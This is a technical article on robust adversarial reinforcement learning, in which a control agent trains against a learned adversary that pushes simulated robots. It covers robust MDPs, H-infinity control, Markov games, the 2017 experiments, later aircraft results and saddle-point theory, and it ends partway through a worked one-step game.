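# Robust adversarial reinforcement learning: training an agent against a learned adversary

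## Reinforcement learning under model error: the background

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, often the controller of a simulated robot, to keep working when conditions differ from those in training. The method trains two learners together. The agent, which the designer wants to make robust, earns reward for doing a task. The adversary interferes, for instance by pushing the robot, and earns reward when the agent does badly. The method takes its name from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017). Later versions let the adversary alter the agent's actions, sensor readings or environment or, with language models, the text it reads. The underlying ideas are older and come from operations research, control theory and game theory.

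### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The standard model of the task is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state s (for a walking robot, its joint angles and velocities), takes an action a (the torques at the joints), receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), where P is the transition function. In a simulator, the physics engine and its parameters (masses, friction coefficients, limb lengths) determine P. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

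A policy, written π, is the rule that maps what a learner sees to an action or to a distribution over actions. In current work it is usually a neural network. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected return, and policy-gradient methods search for one in small steps. If J(θ) is the expected return of a policy with parameters θ, each update has the form θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where α sets the step size. The program estimates the gradient by running the policy for some episodes, then raises the probability of actions that led to more return than expected. A second network, the critic, provides the expected return by estimating the future return from each state. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical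 Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies*, describe this family of methods as one of the main tools of modern reinforcement learning, but note that guarantees are hard to prove even for simple linear control problems.

Most experiments in this field use an existing update rule. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits how far a single update can change the policy's action probabilities. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) achieves a similar effect with less computation by removing the incentive for large changes. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses old experience and adds a bonus for keeping the policy's actions random.

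### Why a policy tuned to one simulator fails

Training on a physical robot is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so engineers often train in simulation and transfer the result to the robot. The simulator never matches the world exactly. Pinto and colleagues give the example of a walker that learns on carpet and then has to cross ice. Training in the real world does not remove the problem. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor note in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) that a car's traction, tyre pressure and mass all change over time. Sensors also add errors. In *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues treat this as a separate case, in which the agent chooses its action from a faulty reading but the world's next state depends on the true one.

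The objective above contains only one transition function. A safety margin that the policy never needs under that function adds no reward, so training will remove it if that increases reward even slightly. Suppose a hopping robot goes faster the further it leans, up to the point where its foot slips. Training will push the lean close to that point. On a slightly smoother floor, the foot slips and the robot falls into a posture it never encountered in training. The network then has to extrapolate, so its next action is likely to be worse than the last.

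The problem also arises without neural networks. In *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) observe that even in small problems with exact solutions, the optimal policy may be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and that estimates of those probabilities are often far from accurate.

### Robust Markov decision processes

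Operations researchers responded by changing the objective. In place of a single transition function the designer specifies an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains every transition function that might turn out to be the true one, and judges each policy by its worst case over the set:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, interprets this formula as a contest in which the decision maker commits to a policy, and an adversary observes it and then picks the transition probabilities that do the most harm. This adversary is a minimisation inside the formula and is not trained.

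An ordinary Markov decision process yields to dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Iyengar proved that the same recursion works in the robust case, with one extra minimisation:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

The proof assumes rectangularity, which means that the adversary's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choices for any other. This assumption is often false. For example, a floor has roughly one friction coefficient, but a rectangular set lets the floor be slippery wherever the robot needs grip and sticky wherever it needs to slide, so the policy guards against a floor that could not exist. Iyengar concedes that this model of an adversary is not always appropriate. Without rectangularity, however, the problem is NP-hard for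 a general uncertainty set, as Xu and colleagues note, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

The designer also has to construct the set. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui build it from data. They count how often each state followed each other state, then include every distribution within a chosen distance of those frequencies, using Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another). With such sets, the inner minimisation reduces to a search over a single variable. Over a horizon of N steps, and to accuracy ε, the robust calculation takes about log(N/ε) times as long as the ordinary one. In a path-planning example in their 2005 article, the robust strategy gave a much better worst-case expected travel time even when the level of uncertainty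 was little more than a guess.

So robustness adds little computation to dynamic programming, but dynamic programming is itself impractical for most robots. The recursion has to solve an inner problem for every action in every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. One of the simulated robots in the 2017 experiments, a two-legged "half-cheetah", has 17 state variables. Dividing each into ten intervals gives 10^17 states. Tessler and colleagues add that it is unclear how a designer would obtain the uncertainty set or whether the theory extends to neural networks. Exact solutions have therefore been limited to small problems.

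### Model error as an opponent

Control engineers had been working on the same difficulty under another name. In *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs*, Başar and Bernhard (2008) describe the basic problem as designing a controller that performs acceptably for a whole family of plants (the systems being controlled). The minimax approach picks the controller that does best under the worst disturbances or parameter variations. Başar and Bernhard trace the idea to the 1960s, when the theory of continuous-time games was not developed enough to turn it into a general method.

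H-infinity control, the mature form of this approach, treats an error in the model as a disturbance acting on a correct model. Suppose a robot has mass m in the simulator and m + d in reality. By Newton's second law, the real robot's acceleration x under a motor force F satisfies (m + d)x = F, which rearranges to mx = F − dx. This is the simulator's equation with an additional force of −dx, so the heavier robot moves exactly as the simulated one would if someone pushed against it whenever it accelerated. Extra friction likewise amounts to extra force at the points of contact, against the direction of motion. A controller that withstands every push up to some size therefore also withstands every error in mass or friction whose equivalent push is no larger.

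Random noise is a poor substitute for such a push. Noise tends to average out, whereas the force −dx on a heavier robot opposes the acceleration every time. Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, make this point when they warn that disturbances caused by model error can be strongly correlated, so that the usual assumption of Gaussian noise may not hold. Hence the opponent. Let u be the control input, w the disturbance and z the error that the controller should keep small. The H-infinity problem is then

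$$\min_{u}\;\max_{w}\;\int_0^\infty \big(z^{\top}z-\kappa^{2}\,w^{\top}w\big)\,dt$$

The opponent's payoff is the total squared error minus κ² times the total squared disturbance it applies. (Control theorists usually write γ for κ, but γ here is the discount factor.) If a controller that starts from rest keeps this payoff at or below zero whatever the opponent does, the total squared error never exceeds κ² times the total squared disturbance. The small gain theorem turns this into a guarantee about model error: the system stays stable as long as the error, viewed as a map from the plant's output back to a disturbance, amplifies by less than 1/κ. A smaller κ protects against larger model errors, but below some threshold the opponent is penalized so little for disturbance that no controller can meet the condition.

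Hu and colleagues give a closely related version that limits the disturbance instead of penalising it. The controller minimises its cost under the worst disturbance whose total squared size is at most one. For linear plants with quadratic costs, engineers can solve the penalised version with the Riccati equation, a matrix equation. For nonlinear plants, the corresponding condition is a partial differential equation, which can rarely be solved exactly.

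### Zero-sum Markov games

Game theory treats the opponent as a player with its own policy. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced what Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, call the first general model of dynamic games. At each stage, both players see the state and choose actions at the same time. Their actions determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. In the zero-sum case, one player's reward is the negative of the other's. Shapley proved that discounted zero-sum stochastic games with finitely many states and actions have a well-defined value.

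Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, brought Markov games into machine learning. An ordinary Markov decision process can represent another player only as a fixed part of the environment. Once the other player can adapt, there may be no policy that is best against every opponent, so Littman adopted a criterion from game theory and judged each policy by how well it does against its worst-case opponent. His algorithm, minimax-Q, adapts Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for every state and action. Minimax-Q adds the opponent's action to the table and, instead of taking the single best action, takes the mixture of actions with the best worst-case return, which it finds by solving a small linear programme at every step.

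Littman tested it on a toy version of soccer played on a four-by-five grid. He trained four policies for a million steps each, pairing each of the two algorithms with a random opponent and with a copy of the same learner. In the test that matters most for robustness, he then froze each policy and trained a new challenger solely to beat it. Later sections call this testing with a fresh attacker. The figures are the percentages of completed games that each policy won.

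| Algorithm and training opponent | Against a random player | Against a hand-built player | Against a fresh attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random opponent | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, another minimax-Q learner | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, random opponent | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, another Q-learner | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The four policies are indistinguishable against a random player. The policy in the last row trained against a learning opponent throughout and did best against the hand-built player, yet it never scored against an attacker trained to exploit it. Q-learning produces deterministic policies, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect block, much as "always rock" loses to paper. Training against a second learner did not make the policy robust, because robustness required a mixed strategy and Q-learning could not represent one.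 The minimax policies did far better against attackers trained to exploit them, but they fell short of the 50 per cent that an optimal policy would secure, and Littman concluded that they had not yet converged.

### The actor, the disturber and the critic

Morimoto and Doya joined the control engineers' opponent to reinforcement learning, in a conference paper of 2000 and a journal version of 2005. Their work is the direct ancestor of the 2017 method. They start from the ordinary reward and add a term for the disturbance:

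$$q = r(x,u) + \kappa^{2}\,w^{\top}w$$

Here x is the state. The actor, the paper's name for the agent, chooses u to make the long-run sum of q large, and the disturber chooses w to make it small. The added term is the penalty from H-infinity control, so a disturbance benefits the disturber only if it lowers the actor's reward by more than κ² times the disturbance's squared size. A single critic estimates the value of each state for both players, which is possible because their interests are exactly opposed.

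The actor and the disturber both learn by trial and error, without a model of the dynamics. Each adds random noise to its output, and after each step the critic compares the outcome with its prediction. If the outcome was better than predicted, the actor shifts its policy towards the noise it just tried, and the disturber shifts away from its own. If it was worse, both shift the other way.

Morimoto and Doya first checked their method against theory. A pendulum is approximately linear near its upright position, so the Riccati equation gives the exact H-infinity solution there. The learned value function converged to that solution, and the actor and the disturber came close to it, though the run started from a controller that already kept the pendulum stable. The second test was the full swing-up task, in which the controller must swing a hanging pendulum back and forth until it stands upright.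 Here Morimoto and Doya computed both players' moves from the slope of the learned value function and a learned estimate of how the inputs affect the motion. They trained with a pendulum of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01, then raised the mass to 3 kg and the friction to 0.3. The robust controller still swung the pendulum up, but a standard reinforcement-learning controller did not.

The standard controller needed fewer swings on the original pendulum, so it had better nominal performance, meaning performance in the unchanged training environment with no adversary. The robust controller gave up some of that speed to tolerate changes in the pendulum. The evidence is thin because it comes from one altered pendulum with two state variables. The 2017 algorithm uses the same design, but it caps the adversary's force instead of penalizing it and is applied to simulated robots with many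 joints.

### Robustness without an adversary

A designer who wants robustness does not have to train an opponent. The simplest alternative is domain randomisation: choose a range for each doubtful parameter, draw a new environment at random from those ranges for each episode, and train one policy on all of them. The objective is the average return,

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{P\sim D}\big[\rho(\pi,P)\big]$$

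where D is the chosen distribution over environments and ρ(π, P) is the expected return of policy π in environment P. Training remains an ordinary optimisation problem with one learner. The weakness lies in the average. Suppose there are ten equally likely environments. One policy earns 100 in nine of them and 0 in the tenth, while another earns 80 in all ten. Domain randomisation prefers the first, 90 to 80, although it fails completely in one world out of ten.

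Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, corrects for this by averaging over the bad cases only:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho \mid \rho \le Q_{\alpha}(\rho)\big]$$

Q_α is the α-quantile, the level that the return falls below in a fraction α of environments. With α at one tenth, the first policy in the example scores 0 and the second scores 80, so the preference reverses. Setting α to 1 gives the plain average, and shrinking it towards zero approaches the worst case of the robust Markov decision process. To train on the worst tenth of environments, a program first has to find them by sampling. EPOpt, an earlier method that Pinto and colleagues cite, does this by varying friction, mass and similar parameters from episode to episode and keeping the worst results.

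Both alternatives depend on a list of what might vary, and Pinto and colleagues argue that nobody can write a complete one. Their adversary does not need this list because a single well-aimed force can stand in for many different errors. It also learns to find the bad cases instead of relying on random draws to produce them. A designer must still choose where the force acts and how large it may be.

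## The original algorithm: an adversary that pushes the robot

Pinto and colleagues frame training as a zero-sum Markov game between the agent, with policy π, and the adversary, with policy ν. At each time step both players see the same state s_t and act at the same moment: the agent picks joint torques a_t and the adversary picks a push w_t. The simulator applies both, computes the next state and issues a single reward r_t. The agent receives r_t and the adversary receives −r_t. The simulated walkers earn reward mostly for moving forward, so their adversary gains from anything that slows them down or trips them. The agent's problem is

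$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t,w_t)\Big]$$

Unlike Morimoto and Doya's disturber, this adversary pushes for free, up to a maximum force that the designer sets.

An agent trained against a fixed pattern of pushes could learn to counter only that pattern, whereas a learned adversary keeps changing as the agent improves. Because the adversary steers training towards bad outcomes, Pinto and colleagues connect their method to conditional value at risk, which averages over the worst fraction α of outcomes. In their method, the adversary's maximum force takes the place of α. Raising it confines training to worse outcomes, and setting it to zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning. The connection is informal because no formula converts a force into a value of α.

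### The training loop

Both policies start from random parameters. The program then repeats two phases.

1. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of episodes in which both players act, keep the states, the agent's actions and the agent's rewards, and use them to update the agent. Do this a set number of times.
2. Freeze the agent. Run new episodes, keep the states, the adversary's actions and the negated rewards, and use them to update the adversary, again a set number of times.

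Freezing one player turns the game into a problem that existing algorithms can handle. If ν does not change, the agent can treat the pushes as part of the physics:

$$P_{\nu}(s'\mid s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\nu(\cdot\mid s)}\big[P(s'\mid s,a,w)\big]$$

This is the transition function of an ordinary Markov decision process, so Pinto and colleagues could use unmodified TRPO for both players. Later users have used PPO and other update rules instead. When training ends, the designer keeps the agent and discards the adversary.

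The original algorithm needs extra simulation because the agent does not learn from the episodes that train the adversary. *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Jia and Choset, 2019) avoids this by updating both players from the same batch, which halves the number of episodes. Each player then faces an opponent that changes with every update.

The loop is not guaranteed to converge, although Pinto and colleagues describe it as running "until convergence". *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites a finding that the method can become unstable even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. A later section works through this case.

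### What the adversary controls

The experiments used standard tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, simulated in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The adversary applies force at points the designer chose in advance.

| Task | The agent controls | The adversary controls |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (a pole on a cart) | A force on the cart | A 2D force on the centre of the pole |
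| HalfCheetah (two legs and a torso) | 6 joints | 2D forces on the torso and both feet |
| Swimmer (three links in a viscous fluid) | 2 joints | A 3D force on the centre of the body |
| Hopper (one leg) | 3 joints | A 2D force on the foot |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 6 joints | 2D forces on both feet |
| Ant (four legs) | 8 joints | 2D forces on all four feet |

Pinto and colleagues give the adversary different controls from the agent's. They reject shared controls as too narrow, comparing them to a student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. Because the adversary exists only in a simulator, it can have what they call "super-powers", which the designer can aim at known weak points. An adversary limited to the robot's joints could not imitate a gust of wind, because joint motors only push one part of the robot against another and cannot change the path of the Hopper's centre of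 mass while it is in the air. The proposed powers also include sudden changes to friction or mass, although the 2017 experiments used only forces.

The trained adversaries learned pushes that make mechanical sense. When the cart is still and the pole leans, the adversary pushes the pole further over. When the cart is moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushes in the direction of travel, so the agent has to speed up even more and may run out of track. A push the other way would do less harm, since the agent could brake. Gu and colleagues saw something similar with a pendulum that has to swing up and stop at the top. Their adversary sometimes pushed in the same direction as the agent, which made the pendulum overshoot.

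In the environment code that Pinto released, the user sets the adversary's maximum force. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces bias the sampled episodes and make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from doing the task. If the robot falls at once whatever it does, learning stops because no action gives a better result than any other, and policy-gradient updates depend on those differences. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, observe that for systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. Gu and colleagues chose their limit by trial, looking for a force that challenged the agent but still let it reach its usual performance. A separate section covers methods that set or adjust the limit automatically.

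### Is model error really a disturbance?

The method depends on the claim, set out earlier, that a force can stand in for an error in the model. A body of mass m that turns out to be 25 per cent heavier accelerates under a force F as the original body would with an extra force of −0.2F:

$$\frac{F}{1.25\,m}=\frac{0.8\,F}{m}=\frac{F-0.2F}{m}$$

With numbers: 50 newtons accelerate a 10 kg body at 5 m/s² and a 12.5 kg body at 4 m/s². A 10 N push backwards on the 10 kg body also brings it down to 4 m/s². (F leaves out gravity, which accelerates heavy and light bodies equally.)

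The adversary's force can also mimic lower friction. The grip of a foot cannot exceed the friction coefficient times the load the foot puts on the floor. If the adversary pushes the foot up with a force equal to a fifth of that load, the floor carries only four fifths of it and the maximum grip falls by a fifth. The total upward force is unchanged, so the robot moves vertically as before, and the effect is the same as lowering the friction coefficient by 20 per cent. The trained Hopper adversary did push upwards when the foot was on the ground.

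The equivalence is exact only if the adversary can apply the right force in the right place. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, write the motion of a simulated robot with an additional force term f:

$$M(q)\,\dot v + c(q,v)=\tau+\sum_k J_k^{\top}(q)f_k+f$$

In this equation, q and v are the robot's positions and velocities, M holds its masses and inertias, c combines gravity and the forces that depend on velocity, τ is the motor torque, and the sum covers contacts with the outside world. For any acceleration the real robot might have, one can solve for an f that gives the simulated robot the same acceleration, but f needs a component for each independent way the robot can move. The Hopper can move in six (horizontal position, height, tilt and three joint angles). Its adversary controls only two numbers, so at any instant it can produce only a small part of the possible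 changes in acceleration, and its push on the foot generally cannot reproduce the effect of a heavier torso.

The cap on the adversary's force also limits this imitation, because the push needed to imitate extra mass grows with F. With a cap of 10 N, the adversary can imitate the 25 per cent heavier body only while F stays below 50 N, and F is largest when a foot lands. Imitating a body of twice the expected mass takes a push of −0.5F, which exceeds the cap when F is above 20 N. The adversary also has to predict F from the state, because it acts at the same time as the agent.

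A constant downward force on a robot's hand matches a hanging weight almost exactly while the robot stands still, but not when the hand accelerates. In *ADAPT* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, the simulated test pulls one hand down with a constant 10 to 40 N, and the real test hangs weights of 1 to 4 kg from the same hand. If the hand accelerated upwards at 5 m/s², a 4 kg weight would need another 20 N, which the constant force leaves out.

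A modest push can't reproduce some errors. Faulty sensors change what the agent observes without directly changing how the robot moves, so Valassakis and colleagues treat them as a separate gap between simulation and reality. If the ground is higher than expected, the foot stops early and the ground suddenly bears the robot's weight. To imitate this, an adversary would have to apply a force of that size at that moment. *PACE* (2026), a study of legged robots, still combines all model errors into one disturbance at the joints, but cautions that contact acts like a sudden step change, which classical guarantees about disturbances may not cover.

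A force adversary can also produce disturbances that no model error would. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) points out that methods that vary physical parameters usually hold them fixed for a whole episode. A pushing adversary can instead mimic the effect of a heavier body at one step and a lighter one at the next, so the agent may guard against sequences that never occur. A rectangular uncertainty set causes a similar problem by making the agent guard against a floor whose friction changes at the worst moments.

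Tests of the assumption give mixed results. Gu and colleagues built a pendulum with two motors on one axis, one for the agent and one for the adversary. They trained in simulation and then for 300 episodes on the hardware, before attaching weights of 20 to 80 g to the end of the 271 g rod. Without a weight, the adversarially trained controller and the ordinary one performed about equally. As the weight grew, the ordinary controller soon failed, and the adversarially trained one earned much more reward on average. The pendulum is a favourable case for the theory because it moves in only one way and a single torque can imitate any change of mass.

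Valassakis and colleagues tested random forces without a learned adversary. They trained policies for a seven-joint robot arm in simulation, applying random forces to every degree of freedom, and then ran the policies on the real arm. The arm reached its target in 86 per cent of trials, compared with 62 per cent after training with randomised physical parameters and 19 per cent after plain training. When the task was to push an object, the figures were 81, 33 and 19 per cent. They ran only seven trials per goal, and they conclude only that random forces did no worse than parameter randomisation. Still, random forces did prepare a policy for a real robot, even though nobody had listed how the robot differed from the simulation.

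Lee and Lee (2026) ran a more direct test in *Taming the Adversary*. They used several methods to train controllers for a simulated pole on a cart, then removed every adversary and measured the cost (lower is better) under a constant sideways force and under changed masses. Each figure is a mean over 20 seeds.

| Training | Unchanged pendulum | Constant force of 6 | Worst combination of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
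| No disturbance | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random force | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Learned force adversary, as in 2017 | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |

In Lee and Lee's experiments, the learned adversary barely changed robustness to force and did not improve robustness to mass. Randomising the masses during training helped a great deal, though the training range covered every mass in the test. On a harder two-link pendulum, random forces gave a lower cost than the learned adversary in at least eight of nine mass combinations. Lee and Lee used a different update rule from the 2017 work and were promoting their own method, so their experiments are not a replication.

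These results are consistent with the algebra, which applies to an agent that withstands every push up to some size. In training, the agent experiences only the pushes that one adversary currently applies, and the most harmful push need not resemble the effect of a heavier pole.

### The 2017 experiments

Pinto and colleagues compared their method with TRPO trained in the unchanged environment. Both used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and trained for 100 iterations on InvertedPendulum and 500 on the other tasks. For each task they trained 50 policies from different random seeds. These are the average returns of the best policy, with no adversary and no change to the environment:

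| Task | TRPO alone | With an adversary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 | 1000 | 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 | 5444 | +6.9% |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 | −1.1% |
| Hopper | 3614 | 3590 | −0.7% |
| Walker2d | 5418 | 5854 | +8.0% |
| Ant | 5299 | 5482 | +3.5% |

The best of 50 runs is a poor guide to a typical run. Adversarial training improved the average over all 50 runs on HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d, the four tasks for which Pinto and colleagues plot the mean. On Hopper, it also greatly reduced the spread between runs. Since the best Hopper and Swimmer policies were no better than those trained without an adversary, the average gain on those two tasks must have come from the weaker runs.

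An improvement in nominal performance is surprising, because training for robustness usually reduces it somewhat, as it did on Morimoto and Doya's pendulum. Pinto and colleagues liken the adversary to hard-example mining, in which a program trains more on the cases it gets wrong. Part of the gain could also come from extra simulation. Each iteration of their method includes the adversary's own episodes, so matching the number of iterations does not match the amount of simulation.

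Each agent then faced a new attacker. The adversarially trained agents kept more of their return than the TRPO agents. But the attacker pushed at the same points as the adversary in training, so the test measures resistance to a kind of interference that the adversarially trained agents had already faced in training.

The tests with changed physics are more demanding, because mass and friction never varied in training. On HalfCheetah, the torso mass ranged from about 3 to 8 around a standard value of 6.36, so the heaviest torso was roughly the 25 per cent heavier body in the example above. Adversarially trained policies kept more of their return than the TRPO policies when the mass changed. They also did better when friction changed, where the TRPO policies lost much of their return, and under most combinations of the two changes on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Hopper's adversary pushed only on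 the foot, while the test altered the torso, so the improvement there can't have come from pushes that exactly imitated the change in mass. A plausible explanation is that the pushes taught the agent a more cautious gait, with more margin for many kinds of error.

Pinto and colleagues did not train agents against random forces or on randomised masses for comparison, so their results don't show whether a learned adversary helps more than any other disturbance would. Later experiments with groups of adversaries included cases in which a single adversary brought no benefit.

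### The same loop on a fixed-wing aircraft

The 2017 method remains a standard point of comparison. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) include it in *RobustRLlib*, a library of 17 robust algorithms, with either TRPO or PPO as the update rule. Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) apply it to a path-following controller for a small uncrewed aeroplane in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*. The aircraft, which weighs 4.9 kg and has a wingspan of 2.1 m, has to fly a figure of eight in simulated wind and gusts, with noisy sensors.

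The agent adjusts the elevator, ailerons, rudder and throttle. The adversary alters six aerodynamic coefficients, which determine the three components of aerodynamic force and the three components of turning moment on the aircraft. A rigid aircraft has six ways to move, so this adversary can affect all of them, whereas the Hopper adversary pushes in too few directions. Within its limits, it can imitate any error in the aerodynamic model. Marquis and colleagues took those limits from flight data and restricted both the size of each change and how fast it can vary. Restricting how fast the changes vary rules out some of the implausible jumps that an unrestricted adversary could exploit.

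The training loop is from 2017, with PPO in place of TRPO. In each iteration, the agent trains on 16,384 simulated steps against a frozen adversary, then the two swap roles. For comparison, Marquis and colleagues trained other agents with random changes to the coefficients, under the same limits. They trained four policies for each combination of method and length, and flew each policy 1,000 times against an adversary that had trained against a separate, conventionally designed controller. The table gives the averages.

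| Training | Iterations | Mean path error (m) | Maximum path error (m) | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 100 | 4.76 | 8.50 | 6.67 |
| Random changes | 500 | 4.94 | 8.81 | 5.16 |
| Adversary | 100 | 5.83 | 10.85 | 5.56 |
| Adversary | 500 | 4.21 | 6.46 | 5.01 |

After 500 iterations, the adversarially trained agents performed better than all the others. They had been the worst after 100, probably because they had not yet converged against an opponent that was also learning. Their advantage is clearest in the maximum error, which was lower for the worst of the four adversarially trained policies (6.76 m) than for the best of the eight trained on random changes (6.92 m). Adversarial training used twice as much simulation per iteration, but that is unlikely to explain the gap, since the other agents' path errors did not fall with longer training.

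The test adversary is fair to both methods because none of the agents had encountered it before. It is also a weaker test than a new adversary trained against each agent, which would target that agent's particular weaknesses.

Marquis and colleagues also trained a new agent for 1,000 iterations and compared it with the conventional controller. Under adversarial changes, the agent's mean path error was 2.77 m, against 5.96 m for the conventional controller. Under random changes, the errors were 2.29 m and 4.98 m. In an example flight, the adversary mostly held the coefficients at their limits, as one would expect when it is not penalized for disturbance, and switched to rapid oscillation as the aircraft came out of a turn. All flights were simulated. Marquis and colleagues caution that other formulations could give different results and leave flight tests to future work.

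## What a saddle point guarantees, and when one exists

The training loop looks for a pair of policies that neither player can improve on alone. Let J(π, ν) be the agent's expected return when it follows π and the adversary follows ν. A pair (π\*, ν\*) is a saddle point, also called a Nash equilibrium, if every policy π open to the agent and every policy ν open to the adversary satisfy

$$J(\pi,\nu^*)\;\le\;J(\pi^*,\nu^*)\;\le\;J(\pi^*,\nu)$$

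The left inequality means the agent cannot raise its return by changing its policy while the adversary keeps ν\*. The right one means the adversary cannot lower that return by changing its policy while the agent keeps π\*. The number in the middle, written v below, is the value of the game.

### The guarantee and its limits

The right inequality makes π\* robust. It gives J(π\*, ν) ≥ v for every ν in the adversary's set, so the agent's expected return never falls below v against any of them. The left inequality shows that no other policy has a better guarantee, because every policy earns at most v against ν\*. If the adversary can do nothing, the agent's expected return without interference is also at least v.

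The floor on the agent's return holds even against an adversary that remembers the whole episode. Once the agent fixes a policy that depends only on the current state, the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process, where memory gives no advantage.

The guarantee does not cover disturbances outside the set. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that an adversary acting through the agent's own motors can represent only a restricted class of dynamics, which may not match the conditions the agent will meet. The value can also be too low to be useful, for example when the adversary is strong enough to topple the robot every time.

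In practice, training yields only an approximate saddle point (π̂, ν̂). Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, measure the error by the duality gap, which in the notation used here is

$$\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\hat\nu)\;-\;\min_{\nu}J(\hat\pi,\nu)$$

The gap is zero at a saddle point. The first term is never below v, because π\* achieves a return of at least v against ν̂. So if the gap is at most ε, the worst-case return of π̂ is at least v − ε.

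Nobody can compute this gap exactly for a simulated robot, because each term requires a best response, and finding one is itself a reinforcement-learning problem. Training a new attacker against the agent gives an estimate of the second term. If that attacker is not the best possible, the agent's worst case looks better than it is and the gap looks too small. The return during training is a poor substitute for this estimate. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that a high return may only mean that the adversary was weak.

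### Who moves first

The max-min value is the return when the agent commits to a policy and the adversary replies. The min-max value is the return when the adversary commits first. For any pair of policies π and ν,

$$\min_{\nu'}J(\pi,\nu')\;\le\;J(\pi,\nu)\;\le\;\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\nu)$$

The left side depends only on π and the right side only on ν. The inequality therefore still holds for the π that makes the left side largest and the ν that makes the right side smallest:

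$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}J(\pi,\nu)\;\le\;\min_{\nu}\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\nu)$$

A player never does worse by moving second. When a saddle point exists, the two sides are equal, because the agent can guarantee at least v by committing to π\* and the adversary can hold it to at most v by committing to ν\*. A game can have several saddle points, but they must therefore all have the same value. Conversely, if the two sides are equal and each player has a policy that attains its side, those two policies form a saddle point.

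Pinto and colleagues take the equality from earlier work on Markov games and look for a pair of policies whose return approaches the common value. The next example shows that the equality can fail, and that a pair's return can equal the common value without the pair being a saddle point.

### A one-step game

Tessler and colleagues use a game with a single state and a single step in a proof about adversaries that add their own action to the agent's, a setting covered in a later section. The agent picks a and the adversary picks b, both between −1 and 1. With the adversary's weight set to one quarter, the agent receives

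$$u^2,\qquad u=0.75a+0.25b$$

The agent wants u far from zero in either direction, and the adversary wants it close to zero.

Suppose both players must choose a single number. If the agent commits first, its best choice is a = 1 or a = −1. The adversary then pushes the other way, which leaves u at 0.5 or −0.5 and the payoff at 0.25. If the agent picks anything between −1/3 and 1/3, the adversary cancels it completely. If the adversary commits first, any push helps the agent, which moves in the same direction. The adversary therefore does best with b = 0, and the agent gets 0.75² = 0.5625. Max-min is 0.25 and min-max is 0.5625, so no saddle point exists.

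Now let the agent toss a coin between +1 and −1. Its expected payoff is

$$\tfrac12(0.75+0.25b)^2+\tfrac12(-0.75+0.25b)^2=0.5625+0.0625\,b^2$$

This is never below 0.5625, whatever b is.

| Agent's policy | b = −1 | b = 0 | b = 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 1 | 0.25 |
| a = −1 | 1 | 0.5625 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Coin toss between them | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.625 | 0.5625 |

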